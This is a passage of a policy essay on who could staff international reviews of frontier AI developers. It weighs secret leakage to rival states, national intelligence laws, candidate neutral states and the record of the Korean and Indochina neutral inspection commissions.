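A host should judge a reviewer by added leakage, meaning what a rival learns from the review that it wouldn't have learned anyway. The simplest way to measure this is in time. Suppose an American developer starts using a new set of methods in January and a Chinese reviewer sees a quarter of them in March. Without her, the methods would reach Chinese developers in August through job changes, publication and their own experiments. If she passes on everything she saw, her country gains a quarter of the methods five months early. At threefold progress a year, that is equivalent to about 12% more computing power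 while the advantage lasts. If an engineer who knows the same methods leaves for Beijing in April, the reviewer's leak puts her country only one month ahead, and the gain falls to about 2%.

The added leak is largest when the developer under review is ahead. A developer that trails by seven months uses mostly methods that the leader already knows or has rejected, so a reviewer from the leader's country would usually learn little of use to engineers at home. Chinese developers also publish more of their weights and methods, which reduces the added leak further. But the leak depends on the developer's own position rather than its country's. A Chinese reviewer would learn less from an American company in tenth place than from OpenAI, and a review body could take that into account when assigning reviewers.

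The baseline of what already leaks can also change. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that American safeguards against distillation have begun to slow Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Distillation is still unlikely to stop completely. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies' efforts to prevent misuse were only partly successful and that stricter controls make products harder to use. But as American companies close other routes, the same reviewer would give away more that was new, which weakens the argument that inspections are harmless because secrets already escape.

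### What American reviewers could learn in China

Chinese developers have some general methods that American engineers lack, though perhaps not many. The Business Times reported that Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, American developers would like to know how the design works. Chinese engineers have also had to train models with fewer and weaker chips, and their techniques for doing so would save any developer money.

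The greater danger for China is probably that the US government would use what reviewers saw. Since November 19, Washington has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A reviewer who checked where a training run took place would learn which data centres Washington should close off. One who examined the training data might find answers from Claude or ChatGPT, which would give Washington evidence for the sanctions it has threatened. A Fudan University commentary already describes the White House's April memo on distillation as part of a new round of technology controls, and Chinese officials could easily see American reviewers the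 same way.

Such facts lose value more slowly than methods do, and their value does not depend on China being behind. Simple averages of technical progress therefore understate China's risk. A review body could reduce that risk by checking the number and type of chips without recording who supplied them, although the location would be hard to hide from anyone who visited.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information about China's progress. Letting American reviewers into Chinese laboratories would be a much larger step than letting those experts travel.

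### What each government can demand of its citizens

China's National Intelligence Law gives the state broad powers over a Chinese reviewer. Article 7 requires citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they know of it. A reviewer could therefore break Chinese law by telling the review body that an intelligence officer had approached them. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on citizens for necessary help, and Article 10 lets the agencies work inside and outside China. Article 28 lets the authorities detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecute them if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

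The law leaves some doubt about how far the duty reaches. It does not explicitly require citizens abroad to steal secrets, it sets no separate penalty for refusing to help, and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights. Chinese officials have said that the government does not ask companies to break other countries' laws. But a reviewer with family in China could hardly count on a court there to protect her if she refused, and a foreign developer has no way to check whether anyone has asked her to help.

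American law has no equivalent, but several narrower powers could be used on a reviewer. Under section 1783 of Title 28 of the US Code, a court can order an American national or resident abroad to testify or hand over a document if it finds this necessary in the interest of justice. Section 1784 allows a fine of up to $100,000 for contempt. Congress can also summon witnesses, and those who refuse to answer can be jailed for up to a year. A committee investigating Chinese AI companies might well want to question an American who had just been inside one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further in one way, because a court order under section 1805 of Title 50 can require a specified person to help secretly with electronic surveillance.

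The American powers mostly involve a court or a public body, and a reviewer can challenge them with a lawyer, so they threaten a Chinese developer less than Article 7 threatens an American one. The difference matters less if the reviewer is willing to talk. The CIA has long interviewed Americans who return from abroad and agree to it. Both governments could promise in a treaty not to question their returning reviewers, but neither could easily tell whether the other kept its word.

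## Which states could supply neutral reviewers?

If reviewers came from neutral states, neither government would have to rely on such promises. But Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on which states are neutral, and people use the term in at least four ways.

### What "neutral" can mean

Permanent neutrality is a legal status. The European powers recognised Switzerland's in 1815, and Austria wrote its own into constitutional law in 1955. The Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral state to stay out of other countries' wars, keep the warring armies off its territory and apply any limits on arms exports equally to both sides. These rules were made for war, but the United States and China are competing in peacetime. They don't stop Swiss engineers from working for Google, or the Swiss central bank from owning shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

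A looser standard is to require only that a state belong to no alliance. India has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but China would hardly regard an Indian reviewer as neutral. India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia that is largely a response to China, and twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020.

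"Neutral" can also describe a state that took no part in a particular dispute. The Korean armistice of 1953 used this definition, which let each side nominate friendly states that had not fought. The definition is hard to apply to AI competition, because a country can take part without fighting, for example by hosting data centres or financing developers.

A review team can work only if both sides accept it. The host government can turn the team away, and the other government can refuse to believe what it finds. Switzerland's experience with Russia shows that legal neutrality does little to secure this acceptance. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. That summer it agreed to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, as it has long represented American interests in Tehran. Russia refused, saying Switzerland was no longer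 neutral, although Swiss neutrality law had not changed. Yet Russia still let Swiss diplomats handle its contacts with Georgia, as they had since 2009. A state's acceptance in one dispute is therefore weak evidence that it will be accepted in another.

Whether a state is neutral enough also depends on the job. American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur in 2025, and China did not seem to mind that three of those cities are capitals of NATO members. But the host of a negotiation provides rooms and guards and learns few secrets, while a reviewer would read training details.

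When a team reviews a Californian developer, the American government would worry mainly about leaks and the Chinese government about leniency. A British reviewer might suit Washington very well but fail to convince Beijing, because Britain is a close American ally. These concerns would be reversed for a review of a Chinese developer. To be acceptable to both powers, a state would need each government to trust its reviewers to protect that government's own developers' secrets and to be strict with the other country's developers.

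### Neutrality can end, or be false from the start

Sweden fought no wars after 1814 and stayed out of military alliances for two centuries. It applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member in March 2024. A Swede hired as a neutral reviewer in 2021 on a four-year contract would have lost neutral status before the contract ended. A review body would need a rule for such cases. Dismissing the reviewer might not help much, because she would take what she had learned back to Sweden.

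Sweden was less neutral than it appeared. In 1994 a government commission reported that Swedish governments in the early Cold War had secretly prepared to receive Western military help. Sweden also shared intercepted communications with American and British agencies.

Crypto AG is a more troubling case. The company, based in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and its Swiss address helped win their trust. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell weakened machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF exposed the operation in 2020. Later that year a Swiss parliamentary committee found that the Swiss intelligence service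 had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company.

Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know whom they were working for. A review team could be compromised in the same way, through software or measuring devices that its members believed to be sound. Making the equipment in a neutral country would not prevent this, so both sides would have to be able to examine it themselves. According to the Washington Post, the Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, because they suspected its Western ties. Chinese officials would therefore have a good precedent for doubting a Swiss device today.

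A neutral state may also change its behaviour because it supplies reviewers. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Kuziemko and Werker compared the foreign aid that countries received before, during and after their two-year terms on the United Nations Security Council. American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a seat, and the effect was larger in years of major diplomatic events. The United States and China might similarly court a country whose citizens helped to decide whether OpenAI or Alibaba could start a training run.

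### Two groupings that third countries joined in 2026

Both powers spent 2026 recruiting partners in AI. The State Department launched the American grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI. By June 2026 its members included India, Singapore, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, but not Switzerland or Brazil, according to the list in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Commission signed for the whole European Union that month, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), so Austria and Ireland, which belong to no military alliance, are tied to the grouping through the EU.

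On November 15 ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some early reports named only nine. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (roughly, "US signs AI supply-chain protection accord with allies to counter China"; Park, 2026) drew on the Financial Times and left out Singapore.

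The declaration matters for staffing because it covers knowledge as well as goods. According to the extracts in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies", including software, materials and know-how, from theft or acquisition by hostile actors. They also call themselves "aligned partners", which is close to the opposite of neutral. The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes. It also does not set up binding joint export controls, according to Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) (roughly, "US and nine countries sign AI supply-chain declaration as EU prepares to follow").

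China still took the declaration as directed against itself. Guancha quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed groups in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, more bluntly called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Neither addressed whether a Singaporean or an Indian could review a Chinese laboratory, and perhaps nobody has asked, but Chinese negotiators would have an easy reason to refuse such a reviewer.

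More European governments may sign. The United States expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to do so soon after the first ten. But three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that some EU members feared the rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Russia and Venezuela among the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on July 16. Others, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, joined two weeks later, according to Fudan University. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the agreement describes an independent organisation guided by the UN Charter. Its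 published aims are cooperation, safety and fair access. On paper, joining it is a weaker commitment than signing the San Francisco Declaration, because none of those aims requires members to guard technology against a rival. American officials may still distrust reviewers from a body that China proposed and hosts.

A country can belong to both groupings. The National listed Kazakhstan as a Pax Silica member in June, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of the Chinese organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan has few AI researchers, but the IAEA has trusted it to host a reserve of low-enriched uranium since 2019. If reviewers only had to be acceptable to both sides, Kazakhstan might be a better source of them than most richer countries.

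### Testing the candidates

The table applies five tests to six countries that people might propose. The lead researcher counts come from The Economist's ranking of conference authors, and "none known" means only that no large public investment has come to light.

| State | Alliances and groupings | Chips and cloud services | State money in frontier developers | Intelligence ties | Technical staff |
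|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No alliance; not named in either grouping | American chips; federal cloud contracts with four American firms and Alibaba | Central bank owns Alphabet and Microsoft shares | Its service knew about Crypto AG | 129 lead researchers; built Apertus |
| Singapore | No alliance with either power; signed the declaration; US Navy uses its bases | American chips; a national language model built on Alibaba's Qwen | GIC, a sovereign fund, has invested in Anthropic | Reportedly helped Western agencies tap cables | 157 lead researchers |
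| India | Quad; signed the declaration | American chips and cloud; blocks many Chinese apps | None known | Receives American geospatial data under a 2020 pact | 28 lead researchers; many more Indians abroad |
| Sweden | NATO and EU; Pax Silica | American chips and cloud | State pension funds own American technology shares | Close partner of the US National Security Agency | Strong universities, no frontier developer |
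| United Arab Emirates | Hosts American forces; signed the declaration | Needs American licences for advanced chips | MGX, a state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic | An Emirati programme employed former American intelligence staff | One leading AI university; trains its own models |
| Brazil | 1947 defence treaty that includes the United States; founding member of the Chinese organisation | American chips and cloud; ByteDance data centre planned | None known | American agencies spied on its president | Few people with frontier experience |

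No country passes every test. All six rely on American chips, so a rule against such dependence would exclude them all. The dependence still matters because the United States could threaten to delay a country's export licences if that country's reviewers were too strict with an American developer or too easy on a Chinese one. China has less leverage of this kind, though it could restrict rare earth exports or other trade.

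State investment is a more direct conflict of interest. If MGX owns part of OpenAI and an Emirati official reviews one of OpenAI's competitors, the official's government could profit if the review delays that competitor or if the competitor's methods reach OpenAI. The Swiss central bank's shares are less worrying because they are part of a broad portfolio and give it no say in how the companies are run. A review body could, for example, bar reviewers whose government owns more than a small share of any frontier developer or has a seat on its board. Such a rule would probably affect the Emirates first and might affect Singapore.

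Switzerland is the strongest candidate, mainly because it has technical staff and belongs to neither grouping. But its researchers are also a source of dependence. Zhang (2026), in *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, described an unusually high density of industry researchers, many of whom work for American companies in Zurich. Ibrahim (2026), in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, asked whether a country that relies on American and Chinese digital services can still be neutral at all. The problem already arises in practice. Gajardo and Fichter (2026), in *Google’s business dealings with Israel*, reported that Google develops some of the cloud services it sells to Israel partly in Switzerland, and that the Israeli army may use them.

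Switzerland is moving closer to NATO as well. In July it joined a partnership for buying ammunition (Swissinfo, *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact*, 2026), and in August it still supported sanctions on Russia (Swissinfo, *Switzerland and Germany reaffirm solidarity*, 2026). Neither step concerns China directly, but if Switzerland responded to a war over Taiwan as it did to the war in Ukraine, China would probably reject its reviewers within days, when both powers would most need someone to confirm what the other was training.

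Brazil has ties to both the United States and China and might be easier for China to accept, but it could fill only a few posts. Singapore has enough qualified people, and its close relations with both countries made it a natural choice until it signed the declaration. Sweden and the Emirates look too close to the United States. India is the most serious loss, because Indians may make up about a quarter of the roughly 400 candidates estimated earlier.

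The two governments could avoid part of the problem by approving reviewers individually instead of agreeing on a list of countries. China might refuse to let India supply reviewers but still accept a particular Indian professor who has worked in Switzerland for twenty years. Judging each person also fits the evidence on bias better than a rule based on nationality.

### Do people from uninvolved states judge fairly?

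Nobody has tested AI reviewers for national bias, and inspectors' individual judgements are rarely public. Researchers have measured national bias in international courts and sports panels because these record how each member voted.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Posner and de Figueiredo analysed judges' votes since 1946 at the UN's main court, which settles disputes between states. Judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time when it was a party. In other cases, they tended to favour the side whose wealth was closer to their own country's and, less clearly, the side with the more similar political system. Military alliances had little or no detectable effect. If reviewers behaved the same way, a team of Swiss and Singaporeans might lean towards the American side, even though neither country is a formal American ally. Adding Brazilians or Indonesians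 would then balance the team better than adding Austrians. However, the court had decided only dozens of cases, and states choose which disputes to bring, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. The court hears complaints against governments, and a judge from the accused country normally sits on the panel. *The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008) used dissents to compare judges hearing the same case. It found no sign that judges punished geopolitical rivals or favoured culturally similar countries. Some judges did favour their own government, and they were more likely to do so when their careers were insecure. At the time, judges served six-year terms and needed their government's nomination to continue, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. Judges' general willingness to defer to governments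 accounted for larger differences between them. AI reviewers may similarly differ in how much risk they tolerate, whatever country they come from.

Sport offers the best evidence on how to choose judges. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006), Zitzewitz compared the marks that judges on the same panel gave to the same performance, and found that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating marked their compatriots higher than the other judges did. In ski jumping, the other judges offset some of this bias by marking those athletes slightly lower, but in figure skating they appeared to trade votes. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge who had helped a Russian pair beat a Canadian one said that her federation had pressed her to do so in return for Russian support for French ice dancers. She later withdrew the statement, but skating's governing body suspended her and the head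 of her federation.

Zitzewitz linked the difference to who picked the judges. Biased judges were less likely to reach the Olympics in ski jumping, where the international federation chose the judges, and more likely to in figure skating, where national federations did. The comparison covers only two sports, which differ in other ways too, but it suggests that a review body should hire and promote its own reviewers rather than let governments, even neutral ones, nominate them. A Swiss reviewer who depends on her government for her next job, for example, has a reason to care about its trade talks with the United States.

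States may reject a reviewer's judgement even when it is fair. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981, has nine members. Each country chooses three, and the other three come from third countries and often hold the deciding votes. In 1984 two of the Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård, whom Iran accused of favouring the Americans. The tribunal temporarily suspended its work, but has since disposed of almost 4,000 claims, including nearly all those from private companies and individuals. Both governments had a strong reason to keep it going, because Americans who won claims were paid from Iranian money in a special account, and the settlement had freed other Iranian assets.

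### What third states would add

The main argument for neutral reviewers is that both powers might believe them. A warning about a Chinese run would be harder for Beijing to dismiss if it came from Swiss and Brazilian reviewers rather than Americans, and Beijing could act on it without seeming to obey Washington. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an AI inspectorate needs credibility as much as access, and that a highly international staff would help it be seen as a neutral arbiter.

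Brundage also used Iran to show that credibility may achieve little. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran's nuclear programme, but Israel and the United States bombed the country anyway. The remaining disputes were about facts that inspections could not easily settle, such as whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. AI reviewers could face the same limit. They could establish the size of a training run fairly well, but both sides might still disagree about what the developer intended to do with the model.

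Adding one neutral member to an otherwise partisan team does not seem to be enough. After a South Korean warship sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to help find the cause. The investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo. Sweden, the only one of those countries outside an American alliance, endorsed only the findings relevant to its own team's work. China never accepted the conclusion. It had strong reasons to protect North Korea, so a more balanced team might have failed too, but this team's make-up gave China an easy objection.

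The other argument is about fairness. A dangerous model could harm people in Kenya or Indonesia, whose governments have no frontier developers to regulate and little say over those in California or Hangzhou. Taking part in reviews would give those governments information and some influence. Governments clearly want such a role. Dozens joined China's new organisation, which China presented as a response to the hopes of the Global South, according to China Daily.

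The two arguments conflict, however, because people trust a neutral reviewer for having no cause to promote, and a reviewer chosen to give Indonesia a voice has one. Indonesia would have more influence through a seat on the governing board, which sets the standards and receives the findings, than through a single reviewer bound to secrecy. The review team could then hire for skill and independence.

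Critics of broad participation point to arms control, where treaties with many members have often had weak inspection powers. Almost every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the treaty has no inspectors. Members can consult one another and complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which began as a two-country agreement, let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's bases at short notice. If an AI body followed the same pattern, third states would gain seats at meetings but little access to training runs.

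The pattern is real, but wide membership may not be its cause. Biological work is hard to verify however many members a treaty has, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a permanent inspectorate, and it lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects in another member state. No member has ever requested one. Large treaties can therefore include strong inspection powers, but governments may be reluctant to use them.

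A treaty's membership and its staffing are also separate choices. The United States and China could sign a bilateral treaty with strong inspection rights and hire Swiss, Brazilian and Kazakh reviewers to exercise them. This would give neutral reviewers more access than a weak treaty with 150 members, but the reviewers' own countries would have no say in the rules.

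## What happened when neutral states inspected in Korea and Indochina?

Hostile governments have handed inspections to third states before. When the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia had to make sure that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons. Their port inspections lasted less than three years, and for much of that time the officers saw little. In Indochina, India chaired similar commissions from 1954. These commissions reached decisions more easily but could not stop violations either.

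### Each side picked its own neutrals

The UN Command, the American-led force that fought for South Korea, first wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. North Korea and China refused. In December 1951 they proposed that neutral nations inspect instead, and only at agreed ports and railway stations, according to Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023), in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents. The side that wanted less inspection therefore proposed neutral inspectors, as a weaker substitute for having the two sides inspect each other.

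The UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. The other side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, which had armed North Korea. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, and in May 1952 each side dropped one name. The final *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1953) defined neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia met that definition although both were Soviet allies. States could also qualify if they had helped one side in other ways, as Czechoslovakia had by sending a field hospital to the North and Sweden had by sending one to the South.

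In August 1952, Swiss foreign minister Max Petitpierre warned his colleagues that Switzerland would be one of "the neutrals of one warring party". Switzerland accepted the role anyway, partly because its conduct in the Second World War had been heavily criticized and it wanted to prove that neutrality was useful. It told Washington that it would act for both sides and not as the UN Command's agent.

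### How the inspections were meant to work

Four senior officers, one from each country, led the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. They took turns presiding, and none had a casting vote. The Commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs of countries were present. Each of its twenty inspection teams had at least four officers, half from each pair, and even a two-person sub-team needed one officer from each pair.

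Ten of the teams were stationed at ports of entry, five in the South and five in the North. Each side could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month through these ports and replace worn-out weapons one for one, but had to report what came in and went out so that the inspectors could check. The other ten teams were stationed near the village of Panmunjom to investigate suspected violations elsewhere.

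The armistice also contained an early form of managed access. Inspectors could check that no extra aircraft or weapons arrived, but had no right to examine secret designs.

Findings went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman, and settled violations by negotiation. The commission could not take final action on a team's report until the four neutrals had evaluated it, so a split among them could hold up the whole process. An inspector who disagreed with the rest of the team could write a separate report, but this counted as "informational only".

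Sources disagree about how many people the four inspecting countries sent to Korea. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, gives 75 Swedes, 96 Swiss and about 300 each from Poland and Czechoslovakia, or roughly 770 people. The historian Prokop Tomek, in a paper in Hays and Polišenská (2018), *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, writes that Czechoslovakia sent 300 of a planned 384 people and that Switzerland sent only 80. The Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC* page gives a total of around 400, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless it leaves out support staff. The Poles and Czechoslovaks brought their own supply and radio units, while the Swedes and Swiss relied on the two armies they were inspecting.

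### The airfield at Uiju

On October 12, 1953, the UN Command asked the Commission to send a mobile team to an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. The Command had intelligence that North Korea had brought in jet fighters, packed in containers, after the armistice took effect. The armistice required the Commission to investigate such reports "without delay".

The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a transport was possible and refused to send a team. They argued that one side could reject an investigation, which Jonsson calls a clear violation of the armistice. They also complained of a formal mistake in the request, so the Commission had to check the original wording. A team reached Uiju on the afternoon of October 14.

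The inspection team searched the airfield but not the surrounding area and found no containers of fighters. There were aircraft at the base, however, and the Swiss member asked for the aviation logbook, which might have shown whether they had been there since the war. The base commander refused to provide it. The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting jointly that the planes dated from the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign such a report, so the Military Armistice Commission never received a joint one.

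The Swedes and Swiss could only guess what their colleagues were doing. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, later found minutes of secret meetings in the Czech foreign ministry's archive and described them in Hays and Polišenská. At the meeting on October 12, a Chinese officer named Bi Ti Lun told the Czechoslovak and Polish members to dispute the need for an inspection and to delay it, saying "We need to gain time." A week later the Czechoslovak delegate complained that the hosts had had more than 46 hours to clear the airfield and leave only bombed-out planes but had not done so, and Bi thanked him for the criticism.

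Smetánka estimates there were about 100 such meetings between August 1953 and June 1954, roughly two a week, and he found records of about 50. A Chinese officer usually explained what line to take in the next day's session. Individual inspectors had little room to act independently. When a Czechoslovak officer who knew about the meetings attempted suicide, American doctors treated him. Chinese officials feared he would talk, and a Czechoslovak report says they recommended moving him even if he might not survive.

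Another writer has argued that the Swedes and Swiss stood up for the Americans in much the same way. Smetánka rejects this based on the Czech files, although those files are unlikely to contain American instructions to Stockholm or Bern. Better evidence against the claim is that Sweden and Switzerland refused to leave the Commission on American terms when Washington pressed them to go, even though both thought it was useless and wanted to leave.

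### How access shrank

Most inspectors in North Korea never got as far as asking for a logbook. At Manpo, a railway crossing from China, they checked about four trains a week. They had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents, and their findings always matched North Korea's declarations. The port of Sinanju had no traffic. In November 1953, Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, saw many boxes of apples when he joined a party of about thirty at the Sinuiju railway station.

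James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, wrote that there was strong evidence that illegal weapons and aircraft were entering the North by other routes. Grafström thought effective control would have required at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. The mobile teams might have partly made up for the shortage, but only four of the ten had gone out by the end of 1953.

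Secrecy was one reason for the obstruction. In February 1954 the Chinese and North Koreans told their partners that import records would reveal how fast the North was rebuilding its industry, which they regarded as a state secret. They thought the other side had chosen the Swedish and Swiss inspectors, and despite those countries' neutrality, they evidently expected anything the inspectors saw to reach the Americans.

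Inspectors had more access in the South at first, but Grafström thought the UN Command handled its reports carelessly. In April 1954 the Command imposed limits like those in the North. Inspectors could no longer see original documents and had to apply before checking troop rotations. South Korea's government was openly hostile to the Communist members. Around New Year 1955 its police chief urged them to leave "peacefully" because nobody could guarantee their safety.

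The Americans also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying. Jonsson reports the accusation but describes no proven case from the 1950s. The accusation was later true of at least the Czechoslovaks. According to Tomek, a 1974 directive shows that their delegation had an intelligence function, and the delegation regularly sent Prague reports on South Korea's military, politics and economy. A review body could have the same problem if China or the United States nominated a close partner. The partner's reviewers would not count as reviewers from a rival power, but they could pass on just as much information.

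Relations improved briefly in 1954, after Sweden and Switzerland threatened to leave. In August, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, called the Communist delegates to Beijing and told them to keep the Commission busy and treat their colleagues better, so that any collapse would be America's fault. The delegates became more cooperative, as instructed, and the four countries agreed on their first joint report the next month.

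On May 31, 1956, the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South, blaming North Korean violations and the Polish and Czechoslovak members. By its count, it had filed 1,969 reports on combat material and the North had filed 162, none of them on aircraft. It did not mention its own restrictions on the inspectors. The teams in both halves of the country returned to Panmunjom in June, and the Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14. A year later the UN Command also dropped the ban on new weapons. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so Jonsson considers the 1956 suspension a violation too.

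### What the Commission did without inspections

For decades afterwards the Commission met at Panmunjom and studied written reports of troop movements. North Korea expelled the two neutral delegations from its own side, the Czechoslovak one in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after their countries had abandoned communism and no longer belonged to that side.

Sweden and Switzerland still keep five officers each in Korea, and two Polish officers visit about twice a year. According to the Swedish Armed Forces, they inspect military units, observe exercises and investigate incidents, but have no contact with the North. In their *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, issued after an April meeting in Warsaw, the three governments claimed a "crucial role" in maintaining the armistice and building confidence on both sides of the line. It is hard to see how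 the Commission builds confidence in the North, because the government there will not talk to it.

Jonsson nevertheless argues that the Commission helped to secure the peace after 1956. Both Korean governments wanted it to stay. A Swedish officer reported in 1957 that a neutral presence where war would probably start first restrained any aggressor, and his successor wrote that North Korean and Chinese officers privately called the Commission the only obstacle to a new war. These opinions come mostly from the Commission's own members or from people talking to them. American troops in the South and a mutual defence treaty explain at least as well why the war did not restart. Jonsson also notes that South Korea began to appreciate the Commission once it no longer hindered rearmament.

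The Commission was more clearly useful for passing messages. After North Korea seized the American spy ship USS Pueblo in January 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations used their contacts with the North to try to mediate. Talks secured the crew's release after eleven months. Zala and colleagues think the Commission's mediation helped prevent escalation in that period. The delegations were useful intermediaries because of the same ties that had made them poor inspectors. An AI review body with members close to each power might also be able to mediate in an emergency.

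Other assessments are also mixed. The Better Evidence Project's *Preventing Renewed Interstate Conflict On The Korean Peninsula* says the armistice bodies had limited impact but credits the early inspections with reducing tension. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what the inspectors in the North described. *Making Neutrality Credibly Work* (Ban, 2020) concludes that the Commission made the peninsula more stable, but that Swedish and Swiss neutrality weakened over time because the two countries depended on the UN Command.

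### Which failures would an AI review repeat?

The hosts' control of access was probably enough by itself to ruin the inspections. At Manpo, even an all-Swedish team would have seen only the trains that North Korea had announced. An AI developer could show reviewers one data centre while it trained a model at another. Large data centres are harder to hide than crates on a railway, because they use a lot of power and need chips from a few suppliers. But the developer controls the records inside the building, and it can alter a log file much faster than an air force can clear a runway. An agreement could list in advance the records that every developer must produce, and treat a refusal as a failed review. If the armistice had included such a rule, the missing logbook at Uiju would have counted against North Korea.

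Members loyal to the side that nominated them made matters worse by warning the host, giving it more time and telling it what the other inspectors were planning. This would happen again if the United States and China each filled half the seats with friendly states. It would be less likely if both had to accept every reviewer as neutral, which is a much stricter test than the one used in Korea. Even then, officers who took orders from their own governments would change their behaviour whenever those orders changed, as the Czechoslovaks and Poles did in 1954.

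Because the commission had an even number of members, disagreements ended in deadlock. When Switzerland abstained, the two Communist members outvoted Sweden, so Switzerland had to vote with Sweden to keep the balance. Swiss officials disliked this because it made them look like one side's advocate. Being outnumbered on every question would be enough to push a fair-minded reviewer towards a bloc.

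In Korea, a tied vote blocked any action, so the side bringing in weapons could continue. In AI review, a tie would stop a training run if the developer needed approval before starting. Two reviewers loyal to China could then block every American application, and two loyal to the United States could block every Chinese one. The likely result is either a standstill or a trade in which each side approves the other's runs without looking closely. If runs already under way could continue unless the team voted to halt them, a tie would favour the developer, even if half the team thought the model was dangerous. The body would have to decide what a tie means at each stage before it chose its reviewers.

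The lack of enforcement had little to do with who the inspectors were. Even a unanimous finding would have gone to the Military Armistice Commission, where the accused side held half the seats. Each army commander was responsible for punishing violations in his own command. An AI review would similarly depend on the government of the country where the developer works to enforce its decisions. If that government won't stop an unapproved run, whether the team that refused permission was Swiss, Chinese or mixed matters little.

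### Did a neutral chair or an odd number help?

*National Support of International Peacekeeping and Peace Observation Operations* (1970), a study by the Washington Center of Foreign Policy Research for the US arms control agency, treated the Korean and Indochinese missions as a guide to problems that any future treaty with on-site inspection would face.

| Commission | Members | Chair | How it decided |
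|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, supervision, from 1953 | Czechoslovakia, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland | Rotating | No way to break a tie |
| Korea, prisoners, 1953–54 | The same four and India | India | Majority |
| Vietnam, 1954–73 | Canada, India, Poland | India | Majority, but unanimity on violations that might restart the war |
| Vietnam, 1973–75 | Canada, Hungary, Indonesia, Poland | Rotating | Unanimity |

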